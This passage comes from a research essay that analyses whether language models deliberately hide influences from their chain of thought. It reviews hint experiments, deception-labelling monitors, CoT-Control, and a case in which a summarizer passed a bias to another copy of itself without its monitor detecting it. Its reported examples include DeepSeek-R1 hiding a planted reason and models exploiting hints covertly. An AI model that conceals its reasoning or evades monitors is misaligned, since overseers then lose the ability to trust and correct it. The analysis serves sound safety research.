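The first term is the probability that the model omits the clue, given that the clue changed its answer and the model believes a reader who would object is present. The second is the same probability when the model believes no such reader is present. If the omission doesn't depend on the reader, D should be zero.

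Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 percent chance that a model is withholding clues and a 95 percent chance of mere absence, meaning that the influence never reached a reportable form. If the model is withholding, it omits the clue 90 percent of the time when watched and 40 percent of the time when unwatched, the latter for ordinary reasons such as brevity. Under mere absence, it omits the clue 70 percent of the time whether or not it is watched, and otherwise mentions the colleague only because the line is there to read. D is then 0.5 for withholding and 0 for absence.

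Someone runs one question both ways, and the model omits the clue when watched but mentions it when unwatched. This pair of results has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 under withholding and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 under absence. The likelihood ratio, 0.54 / 0.21, is about 2.6. Multiplying the initial odds of 5 to 95 by 2.6 raises the probability of withholding from 5 percent to about 12 percent, so withholding is still unlikely. Four independent pairs with the same result would multiply the initial odds by about 44 and raise the probability to about 70 percent.

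Researchers have to choose the pairs before anyone sees the results. Even if the model never withholds anything, about 21 of every 100 pairs will look like this one, so a researcher who searches for four examples will easily find them. A contrary pair, in which the model mentions the clue when watched and omits it when unwatched, has a likelihood ratio of 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19, which more than cancels one favourable pair. Four rewordings of a single question are not really independent, because the same quirk of the question might explain all four.

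The result also depends on the side effects of being watched. Suppose a strict grader makes the model write more tersely, so that under mere absence it omits the clue 80 percent of the time when watched and 60 percent when not. The likelihood ratio for each pair then falls to about 1.7, and four pairs raise the probability of withholding to only about 30 percent.

### A habit that responds to monitoring

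The example leaves out a more serious rival explanation. A model may have learned in training to omit certain things whenever the text contains signs of monitoring, such as the word "grader". This habit could produce the same omission rates as deliberate withholding, 90 percent when watched and 40 percent when unwatched. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations would then be 1, so collecting more pairs would not help distinguish them.

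Suppose the initial probabilities are 5 percent for withholding, 20 percent for this kind of habit and 75 percent for mere absence. After the same four pairs, absence falls to about 6 percent, while the habit rises to about 75 percent and withholding to only about 19 percent. Further pairs can never raise withholding above 20 percent, because the habit remains four times as likely. Observer dependence alone therefore can't distinguish withholding from this kind of habit.

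Training can plausibly produce something like this. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarize loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which passed the bias to the other copy without the monitor detecting it. Smith and colleagues think the model more likely learned a reflex to describe some nationalities more harshly than a scheme to fool the monitor, because the training was so narrow.

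To separate the two explanations, researchers have to vary the signs of monitoring independently of the reader's likely reaction. They could include the usual language about graders but tell the model that this grader wants to hear about colleagues' advice. They could also omit that language and let the model infer from an unrelated email that someone who objects will read its text. Withholding should decrease in the first case and increase in the second, while a habit tied to the word "grader" should produce neither change.

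### Labels based on a single transcript

Most existing schemes start from a broader idea of deception. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve "some outcome other than the truth", without requiring the system to have beliefs or intentions. This definition is sensible for cataloguing risks, because a misled user may come to harm whatever the cause, but it doesn't help explain why a model left something out.

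*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) added stricter rules for labelling individual responses. A monitoring model, GPT-5-Nano, reads the question, the chain of thought, the answer and a reference answer. To label a response deceptive, it must identify who would be misled, what they would falsely believe, and what evidence points to deception rather than a mistake. The rules exclude harmless omissions and plans that the monitored model considered but abandoned. If the evidence is unclear, the monitor labels the response "none".

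These rules avoid many of the errors that Summerfield and colleagues criticized. When unclear cases are excluded, human annotators agreed with 94 percent of the monitor's deception labels, and the monitor caught 89 percent of the responses they identified as deceptive. Three other models applied the same rules to 600 responses, and their labels matched the monitor's on 69.5 to 81.7 percent of them.

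The rules can miss deliberate omissions from the chain of thought, though, because the evidence of deliberateness has to appear in the transcript, usually as a written plan to mislead. If a model leaves both the clue and the plan out of its text, the monitor should answer "none". Asad and colleagues say that this label doesn't certify a response as safe. Their caveat matters for anyone using their deception rates, because a model that became better at hiding its plans would receive a lower rate.

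Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the seven tests in *From Hallucination to Scheming*. Their taxonomy runs from behavioural deception, a side effect of training, to strategic deception, which the model selects because it advances an objective. To call a case strategic, they want evidence that the system has an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selected the output for that reason. They suggest looking for it by changing incentives, reading chains of thought, comparing stated intentions with later actions, and examining internal states.

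The tests for observer dependence, selectivity and adjustment rely on much the same evidence. But Shi and colleagues do not separately require that the model could have reported what it left out. They count a missing step in a chain of thought as behavioural deception even if the omission isn't deliberate. This would put a nudge, an unreportable state and a habit in the same category, although they need different remedies.

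They also found that all 50 benchmarks they surveyed tested fabrication, while only 18 percent tested omission. They say this is because testing for omission requires someone to specify what the model should have said. The tests for use and ability to report help with this because they establish what there was to report and whether the model could have reported it.

### Defining intention by what would change the behaviour

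*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention formally. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. But he would still start the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

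In the chemistry example, the possible actions are omitting the colleague and mentioning the colleague, and the outcome is that the grader doesn't find out. A simplified version of their condition is:

EU(omit) ≤ EU(mention, with the grader ignorant anyway)

EU is expected utility, or how well the model expects to do by its own standards. If the condition holds, omitting the colleague had no advantage beyond keeping the grader ignorant. The full definition allows several reasons at once, so a model might intend both to keep the grader ignorant and to keep its text short. It also excludes outcomes that contribute nothing to the choice, such as Alice's burning car.

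Nobody can read a model's utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome and sees whether the behaviour changes. When a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, it told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user medical help. To test for withholding, the experimenter could tell the model that a filter will delete any mention of the colleague before the grader sees the text. The prompt should also give the model some small reason to be thorough. Without one, the model would have no reason to prefer mentioning the colleague, and might still leave the mention out.

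This version is more precise than "because of its expected effect on a reader", but it doesn't rule out habit. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it may attribute intention to any system that adapts when its circumstances change. A habit that responds to signs of monitoring might also respond when the model learns of a filter.

They also report a case where the definition fails. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence revealed what the text was about, or made avoiding harm more important to GPT-4 than being helpful. Any sentence about a grader could have similar side effects, so it is worth trying several ways of guaranteeing the same outcome.

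### Models that play many parts

All of these comparisons seem to assume that the individual who stays silent in one trial is the same one who speaks up in another. That is true of a chimpanzee, which has one body and one memory, but a model can play a trader in one conversation and a chemistry tutor in the next. This is also why Summerfield and colleagues object to the word "pretending", which implies that a model has its own beliefs, separate from the role it plays.

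The definition of deliberate withholding doesn't require a lasting self. It requires that an internal state about the reader affected what the model wrote in a given text, and both the state and the omission can occur within one run. Separate runs are also easier to compare than separate trials with a chimpanzee, because a model that keeps no memory between runs starts each one in the same condition, while a chimpanzee learns from each trial and gets tired or full.

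The text is most of what persists within a conversation. Shkolnikov's models couldn't recover a secret choice that had never been made, but once a choice was in the conversation, they followed it about 99 percent of the time. If a developer deletes the chain of thought between turns, the model may no longer have its earlier reason for hiding something. An experimenter who tests for adjustment over several turns needs to know which text is still in the model's context.

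Role-play is a harder problem, because a model that takes a scene for fiction may have its character hide something from a fictional manager without expecting to mislead any real person. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts from MASK, a widely used honesty test, looked like prompts from real use. The larger and newer models mostly judged the prompts implausible, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Researchers can reduce this problem with more realistic prompts, but they should also state which reader the model is supposed to be keeping ignorant.

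A model can deliberately withhold a reason that someone else supplied. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted a hateful reason in DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought as it compiled a list. When they later asked about the list, its chain of thought included the line "But the user must never know", and its answer gave calm academic reasons instead. If that thought shaped the answer, the model withheld the hateful reason deliberately. That wouldn't show that DeepSeek-R1 tends to hide its reasons when nobody has planted one.

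## Experiments that slip a hint into the question

The chemistry question with the colleague's opinion is an example of a hint experiment. Researchers have run thousands of questions like it, and most claims that chains of thought are unfaithful rely on the results. Researchers ask each question with and without the hint, which provides one control that Summerfield and colleagues found missing elsewhere. But they designed these experiments mainly to measure how complete the chain of thought was, and any of the five causes can make it incomplete.

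### How the experiment works

The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question without a hint and records the answer, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the answer doesn't change to the hinted option, the experimenter sets the case aside, because the hint may have had no effect for the model to report. In the remaining cases, a person or another model reads the chain of thought and decides whether it mentions the hint. Some researchers count any mention, while others count only a statement that the hint affected the answer.

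Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biases to the prompts, such as example questions whose right answer was always (A). These biases could lower accuracy by as much as 36 percent, and the models' explanations systematically omitted them.

Later versions are stricter. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints and only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, which makes it easier to attribute a changed answer to the hint. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model choosing among four options will sometimes pick the hinted one by chance.

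Luck matters most when the experimenter runs each version only once. Suppose a model picks C in 20 percent of runs without a hint and in 50 percent with one. Its answer will move to C in 40 percent of pairs (0.8 × 0.5), but it would move to C in 16 percent of pairs even if neither version contained a hint (0.8 × 0.2). The hint may therefore have made no difference in as many as 16 of every 40 cases the experimenter keeps, and a completely candid model could mention the hint in only 60 percent of them.

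Repeated runs show much more clearly what a hint does. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told three small open models that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular option was right. They tested each model on 800 combinations of question and hinted option, with 200 to 500 runs of each version. Unless the model was already nearly certain, each source added a roughly constant amount, on average, to the log-odds of the hinted option. The log-odds of an option with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). Adding 1 would raise a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent, but one of 10 percent only to 23 percent.

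The professor had the strongest effect, and the friend had about the same effect as the dog. In two of the models, the hinted option also became more likely when the prompt described the source as right only 25 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing among four options, or even as never right. A model that treated the hint purely as evidence would have ignored it in the first case and moved away from the hinted option in the second. So part of the effect looks like a nudge. But the effect can't all be a nudge, since one model wrote "I must trust the Dog's intuition", and hints against an option made it less likely. These are very small models, and a larger one might take better account of how reliable a source is.

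### Two models and six kinds of hint

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newer models have long since replaced both.

There were six kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had given the same answer before, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, a piece of grading code that revealed the answer, and an answer obtained improperly. In one prompt of the last kind, the model was told that it had "gained unauthorized access to the system", what the answer was, and that it could decide whether to use it.

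Anthropic reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time. If models were hiding the influences that made them look worst, they should have mentioned hints involving unauthorized access less often than other hints. DeepSeek-R1 did mention them less often, at 19 percent, but Claude mentioned them 41 percent of the time, well above its average.

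This is a rough check on selectivity, and the two models gave opposite results. Claude's result is hard to reconcile with a general policy of hiding compromising hints, although the prompt was worded almost as a request to discuss whether to use the answer. DeepSeek-R1's result is consistent with such a policy, but also with a trained habit of avoiding the subject of break-ins. The hints may also have differed in strength.

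Anthropic reasonably rejects the idea that the models were just being brief, because the chains of thought that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it. But the models also seemed to mention hints less often on harder questions, which probably need longer working, so difficulty could explain both the length and the omissions.

Chen and colleagues also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to exploit the hints in more than 99 percent of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. Instead, they often made up a justification for the wrong answer. A made-up justification can be part of concealment as defined here, but a model can also write one because training has taught it to end on a certain letter and it needs some reasoning that leads there. The researchers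 hoped that training on difficult maths and coding problems would make models rely more on their written reasoning. This training made mentions of the hints more common at first, but they levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another.

### Twelve open-weight models

In *Lie to Me*, Richard Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He used 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought depended on the hint to reach its answer or at most mentioned it.

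By this standard, the models credited the hint in 69.7 percent of cases, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's parameter count had little to do with its rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice the 39 percent that Chen and colleagues had found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge was more lenient. A mention rate such as the 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1 therefore depends on the prompts and the judge as well as the model.

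The choice of judge matters even more for selectivity. Young also used a second method, which counted any chain of thought containing certain phrases as acknowledging the hint and sent the rest to a panel of three models. The table shows the percentage of cases that each method counted as acknowledging the hint.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
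| A professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The grading system's expected answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Unauthorized access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

*Lie to Me* concludes from the first column that models acknowledge social pressure less often than rule-breaking. But the professor hint ranks second-lowest in that column and highest in the other, probably because models nearly always mention the professor but often don't say that the professor's opinion decided their answer. In the chemistry example, that omission is the one that matters, because the experimenter already knows that the colleague's opinion is in the prompt.

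Models acknowledge unauthorized access more often than most other hints with both methods. A model trying to hide its misconduct should acknowledge it less often. Young suggests that training may have taught models to flag ethical violations, in which case a habit of disclosure could mask some withholding. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that these models generally keep their most compromising influences out of the chain of thought.

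### Silence in the answer and silence in both texts

Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "unauthorized" and found them in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only about 28.6 percent of the answers. His companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, used the same kind of search. As noted earlier, 55.4 percent of cases in that paper had keywords only in the chain of thought, and 11.8 percent had none in either text. Another 32.4 percent had them in both, and 0.5 percent had them only in the answer.

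The gap between the two texts is weak evidence of concealment, because the prompts told models to select exactly one answer and many replied with only a letter. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned a hint in none of its 819 answers, but an answer that consists of "B" also leaves out the rest of the reasoning. To show that models single out the hint for omission, a researcher would have to compare how often they mention it with how often they mention other parts of the reasoning that mattered as much, using only answers long enough to include them.

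Some of the longer answers are more suspicious. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about diabetic patients and urinary catheters. Its chain of thought included the fact that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported option B. But its answer text justified the hinted option D with a mechanism involving diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the chain of thought. In another case, GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its chain of thought that it would not state outright that D was false, "to avoid confusion". If that plan caused the omission, the omission was deliberate by the definition used here. However, the stated motive was harmless, and the plan was to leave out the model's doubt about D.

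When asked about a survey on media freedom, DeepSeek-R1 told the user that its answer came from the hint about unauthorized access to the answer key. Chen and colleagues found that the model mentioned this kind of hint at a low rate, but this example shows that it was able to do so.

Young hypothesizes that training, by rewarding correct answers, encourages models to use whatever helps in the chain of thought and then present a clean result. If so, they may leave the hint out of the final answer from habit or because mentioning it serves no purpose. The experiment has no condition that could distinguish this from deliberate withholding.

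The 11.8 percent of cases with no keyword in either text matter most to someone monitoring the chain of thought. They were rare for the professor's opinion (2.4 percent) but made up about 17 percent of cases for both unauthorized access and the model's own earlier answer. The higher rate for unauthorized access may not mean that models selectively avoided mentioning the stolen answer, because Young searched only for "unauthorized", "stolen", "leaked" and "confidential" for that hint. A model that wrote "the answer key says B, so I'll go with B" would be counted as not mentioning it. The method can also err in the other direction, because the keywords for other hints include everyday words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can easily turn up in ordinary reasoning. Someone would have to read the 1,236 cases with no keyword to know how many really didn't mention the hint.

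### Contradictory answers with no hint at all

Planted hints are unusual in questions, so models may respond to them in unusual ways. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for omissions without planting hints. They asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where answering "yes" to both or "no" to both is contradictory.

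One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, the reason it gave was that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat is in the Southern. For the same reason, it should have answered yes when asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, but it answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of these, the reason it gave was that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any meaningful sense.

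The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did at least 50 percentage points better on one question than on the other. The model also had to lean towards "yes" or "no" across similar questions, and its errors had to go in the direction of that lean. Out of 4,834 pairs, the share that met these conditions ranged from 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 0.37 percent. An earlier version had reported 3.2 to 19.6 percent, and the figures fell when the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions.

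Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the pattern as post-hoc rationalization, but acknowledge that a different wording may instead lead a model to recall different facts. Models sometimes gave different release dates for the same film depending on how the question was worded. But in a median of 18 percent of the unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts both times and changed only its argument, which faulty recall can't explain. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, only the facts changed, so faulty recall may account for many of those.

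These omissions are unlikely to be deliberate. A planted hint is a sentence in the prompt that the model could cite, but the influence here is a general lean towards "no", and a model would need some representation of its own tendencies to report it. The researchers found signs of the lean in the models' activations before the models had written any reasoning. However, a lean can be present in the activations without the model representing it as a lean, just as a person can have an accent without hearing it.

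The researchers found another kind of gap in competition mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, had to find every positive integer n for which a certain equation has solutions. It tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and then claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every n above 1. The text contained no such examination. The answer was correct, but when the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it called the step invalid. This shows that the model could recognize the flaw when shown the step, but doesn't establish that it had noticed the flaw while solving the problem.

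### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to counting every omission of the hint as unfaithfulness. A chain of thought compresses an enormous amount of computation into a few paragraphs, so it has to leave things out. In their view, a text that omits the hint may be incomplete but still accurately describe the reasoning it does cover.

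The researchers first reproduced the usual result. Across three small models and three kinds of hint, at least 80 percent of the chains of thought failed to credit the hint that had changed the answer. They then replaced each of these chains with three dots to see whether the model would still give the hinted answer. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases, and in one setting in about 60 percent. In those cases, the chain of thought had helped to produce the answer.

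Their other main argument uses a measure called faithful@k. People sometimes describe it as showing that models mention hints more often when they have room to write more, but Zaman and Srivastava decided against forcing longer texts. They increased the number of texts instead. For each question, they generated 128 chains of thought and kept the n whose answer moved to the hinted option. If c of those credit the hint, the probability that a random selection of k texts contains at least one that does is:

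faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if 10 of 100 texts credit the hint, faithful@1 is 10 percent and faithful@16 is about 84 percent.

When the hint was a professor's opinion, faithful@16 came close to 90 percent for Google's gemma-3-4b-it and stayed below 50 percent for two small Llama models from Meta. It barely rose when the hint was metadata or black squares marking the suggested option. A larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, improved with all three kinds of hint. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, because extra samples wouldn't help if the model were truly unfaithful.

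That conclusion doesn't follow, because faithful@k can never fall as k increases, whatever the reason for the omissions, just as rolling a die more times never lowers your chance of seeing a six. A model that deliberately withheld the hint but mentioned it by mistake in one text out of ten would produce the same curve as one that sometimes left it out without intending to hide it.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that if models acknowledged hints at random, the curves for all three hints should rise similarly. But the curves can differ if the starting rates are very different. On one set of questions, with one text per question, gemma-3-4b-it acknowledged the metadata hint in only 10 of 2,282 cases. At that rate, 16 attempts would include at least one acknowledgement about 7 percent of the time, and the curve would look almost flat.

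The automated judge is another weakness. It agreed with the researchers' own reading on 80 of 100 chains of thought. The reported error rates imply that 16 of the 100 credited the hint, and that the judge found 5 of these and wrongly flagged 9 of the other 84. A judge that always answered "no, the hint was not credited" would therefore have been right more often, 84 percent of the time.

Wrong flags are especially harmful to faithful@k, because one among the k texts is enough for the model to count as crediting the hint. If a judge independently flagged 9 in every 84 silent texts by mistake, a model that never credited the hint would still score about 84 percent at k = 16. The curves for metadata are flat, so the errors can't be spread that evenly. They may be concentrated in texts that mention the professor without deferring to the professor's opinion, which would inflate the curve that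 rose most. Zaman and Srivastava's other findings held up when they repeated the tests using only texts without hint words, but they didn't check faithful@k this way.

The measure is more useful for testing whether a model can report a hint's influence. If a human reader confirms that even a few texts credit the professor, the model can describe that influence when answering that question. It is then less likely that the other texts leave it out because the model was unable to report it. For the metadata and black-square hints, there is almost no such evidence from the small models.

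### Many small nudges

In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues moved pieces of text from one prompt to another to trace how a hint can change an answer without appearing in the chain of thought. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and found 40 questions on which a professor's wrong opinion made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

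They then took the first sentence of this chain, added it to the question without the hint, and let the model continue from there 100 times. They did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The model didn't see the professor's opinion in any of these runs, so any extra support for the hinted answer had to come from the copied sentences.

The more sentences they transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, and the model didn't immediately correct the biased reasoning when it took over. The word "Wait", which signals second thoughts, also appeared 30 percent less often in hinted chains. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", and it works much like the toy model with 25 sentences.

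Zaman and Srivastava found something similar by swapping whole chains of thought. They paired an unhinted question with a chain written with a hint, and a hinted question with a chain written without one. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the first pairing raised the probability of the hinted answer in all three small models, even though the chain never mentioned the hint. The second pairing often had an effect of about the same size, so the hint also affected the answer directly. When the hint was metadata, which simply states the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, and post-hoc rationalization is a better description of the chain.

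The nudge explanation fits these results well, but they don't rule out deliberate withholding. A model could decide to follow the professor and then write a plausible argument to hide the hint's influence. A good argument would also sway a copy of the model that never saw the hint, and would sway it more as the copy read more of it. The gradual increase makes a single glaring false step unlikely, but a skilled cover story wouldn't contain one. The main reason to prefer the nudge explanation is that it requires only a slight bias at each step, while a cover story requires the model to represent the hint, a reader and how that reader would interpret the text.

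### How much omission to expect

A mention rate of 25 percent looks bad only if we expect a rate close to 100 percent. To tell whether models leave out hints unusually often, we need to know how often they leave out influences they have no reason to hide.

Job applications are a doubtful source for this baseline, because a suspicious reader could argue that a model has good reason to hide discrimination. A candidate's apparent ethnicity or gender can change a model's decision, and Macar and colleagues note that chains of thought virtually never mention such biases.

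Medical diagnosis is a better test case. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B descriptions of patients with 22 attributes and had it choose among 10 thyroid conditions. They removed one attribute at a time and compared up to 2,000 chains of thought with and without it. They then used the two rates of correct answers to calculate the minimum share of correct answers that the attribute influenced, with the same method that gave 57 percent for the colleague's line.

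The patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24 percent. If the model had reported everything that influenced its answers, it would have cited each attribute at least that often, but it almost never cited either as part of its reasoning.

The model has no obvious motive for hiding a patient's sex from someone who has just supplied it for a diagnosis. Post-hoc rationalization doesn't explain the omission either, because Bürger and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the right answer without a chain of thought. When they added the attribute at the point where the model had settled on its answer, leaving the earlier text unchanged, they saw only about 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine entry. Most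 of the influence must therefore have come through the earlier text, as the nudge explanation predicts.

So a model can omit a genuine influence nearly every time without having anything to hide. But a hint is much more conspicuous than one entry among 22, because it names an answer and often has no other connection with the question. Judging the omission of 75 percent of hints against that rate is therefore too generous to the models. A fairer test of selectivity would compare a harmless hint with a compromising one that is equally strong and conspicuous. Guo and colleagues' method could help to match their strength, since it measures how much each source moves each answer.

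The nearest thing to evidence of selectivity so far is Young's comparison of the professor's opinion, a fairly innocent influence, with the stolen answer key. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the scorer, models credited the key more often than the professor, but the other scoring method reversed the order. Because the result depends on the scoring method, it can't support much of a conclusion.

Hint experiments are most convincing as evidence of use, provided that researchers run each version of the question many times. They show possession only where a chain of thought gives the hint as a reason for the answer. The standard design also keeps the same reader in both versions, so it can't show whether a model would have been more forthcoming with someone else.

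## Experiments that change instructions, observers or training

A hint experiment changes only the question. Researchers can also keep the question the same and change the instructions about what to write, what the prompt says about the reader, or the model's training. The simplest of these experiments tests whether a model can keep something out of its chain of thought at all, an ability it would need to withhold anything deliberately.

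### Keeping a word out on request

Yueh-Han Chen, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, gave 13 models problems to solve, each with an instruction about the chain of thought. Some instructions require the model to leave something out, such as the word "chromosome" when working through a genetics problem. Others require it to add something, such as a given word after every sentence, or to change its style, for instance by using only lower-case letters. Their test collection, CoT-Control, contains 14,076 such tasks, which they built from established benchmarks in science, programming and other subjects.

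Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the instructions in 2.7 percent of its chains of thought, compared with 61.9 percent of the time when they applied to its answer text instead. The conference version of *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports 5 percent compliance for its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, a summary by some of the same researchers, gives a range of 0.1 to 15.4 percent across all 13 models. The low compliance wasn't due to misunderstanding, because the models often wrote in the chain of thought that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it.

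Larger models complied somewhat more often, though the advantage levelled off. Harder problems, longer reasoning and reinforcement learning all made compliance rarer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a good score. Over the course of such training in mathematics, compliance by the small open model OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math fell to less than a tenth of its earlier level. The researchers don't know why, but they found that chains of thought were harder to control when the model needed them to get the right answer. Perhaps a model that relies on its chain of thought to solve a problem has little room to follow other instructions about how to write it.

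A model that can't avoid the word "chromosome" when asked to is unlikely to have deliberately suppressed something else. It resembles a three-year-old who wants a competitor to look in the wrong place but points to the right one.

Models in the hint experiments typically failed to credit the hint far more often than any of the 13 models obeyed CoT-Control, but this gap doesn't show that most of those omissions had a cause other than suppression. Avoiding the word "chromosome" is hard because the genetics depends on it, whereas a model can solve a chemistry problem without mentioning a colleague. A fairer comparison would tell the model to follow the colleague's advice and keep the colleague out of its text, then count how often it did both.

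Following an instruction to avoid a word also doesn't prove that a model can withhold information. A model told to avoid "chromosome" can instead write "the long strand of DNA that carries the gene", which conveys the same information.

### Obeying an instruction and having something to hide

OpenAI's researchers acknowledge in their summary that an ideal test would use models that had developed harmful aims of their own. They instead tested whether models obey instructions, because current models seem to have no reason to hide their reasoning. Even a model with a reason to hide its reasoning might fail to, either because it is unreliable or because it honestly reports what it is doing. The researchers assume that the ability to obey such instructions develops in much the same way as the ability to hide a harmful aim.

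That assumption could easily be wrong, because a model may have practiced one much more than the other. Training may have penalized it thousands of times for mentioning something graders disliked, but may never have rewarded it for avoiding an arbitrary word in its chain of thought.

One reader of the researchers' post was more worried that a model would steer its reasoning towards reasonable-sounding excuses than that it would avoid particular words. The researchers expect steering to be harder, since models did worse on their more difficult instructions. That is plausible for an elaborate excuse, but less so for one that closely resembles what the model would have written anyway. Another reader pointed to a different test, in which models try to complete a side task covertly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 0.8 percent of the time, and the later Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.6 percent of the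 time. A low score on CoT-Control therefore doesn't rule out other kinds of covert behaviour.

The researchers also tried to give models an incentive by telling some that a monitor was reading their chain of thought and others that the test measured how well they could control it. Compliance rose by up to 4 percentage points. This isn't clear evidence of observer dependence, because the models already had an instruction to follow, and telling them that somebody is checking may only make them try harder to follow it. To measure D, the difference between how much a model omits when its reader would object and when its reader wouldn't, the experimenter would have to drop the instruction and see whether the model left anything out unprompted.

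The low scores date from March 2026, and not every model had them. In October, Cheng pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control over its chain of thought than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because CoT-Control didn't exist yet. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that newer models are better than older ones at omitting specified content when told to.

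That finding applies only to models with explicit instructions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work, notes that the finding comes with no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. Models also still have difficulty leaving something out consistently when their reasoning is tens of thousands of words long. Even so, when something is missing from a model's written reasoning, the argument that the model couldn't have kept it out is becoming a weaker defence.

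OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning can also increase this kind of control, and so can training on text that other models wrote. This would conflict with the CoT-Control result if all reinforcement learning had the same effect, but the effect may depend on what the training rewards. A small model practising mathematics, for example, gets no benefit from obeying odd instructions about its wording.

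### Doing the work without writing it

A model may also leave out a step because it no longer needs to write it down. Almost all current language models are transformers, which compute each new piece of text by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only as text the model has written. If a problem requires more consecutive steps than one trip up the stack allows, the model has to do some of the work in its chain of thought.

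Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned this argument into a measurement in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat a network as a circuit of simple operations, each combining at most two numbers. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. For example, adding four numbers takes three additions but has a depth of two, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results.

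Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of [ max over paths P in C of Length(P) ]

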